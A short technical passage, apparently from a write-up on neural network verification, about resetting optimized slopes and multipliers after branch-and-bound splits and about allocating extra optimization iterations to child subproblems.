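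Resetting selected parameters makes more sense when it is clear which ones are causing the problem. Untrained slopes are good candidates, because resetting them discards no optimization. Resetting a trained slope or an older multiplier can lower the bound, because the other parameters were optimized given its value. The verifier should therefore evaluate the bound after a partial reset and undo the reset if the bound falls.

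Extra iterations are useful after a split that changes many coefficients or leaves the starting bound well below the parent's. The verifier should batch these children separately, because a batch runs until its slowest member finishes. De Palma and colleagues adjust the number of iterations for the search as a whole, so giving extra iterations to individual children would need a separate rule. The step sizes also have to be large enough for the distance the parameters must move. For the multipliers that started at 10, a line search or a cold start would help far more than another 20 small steps.
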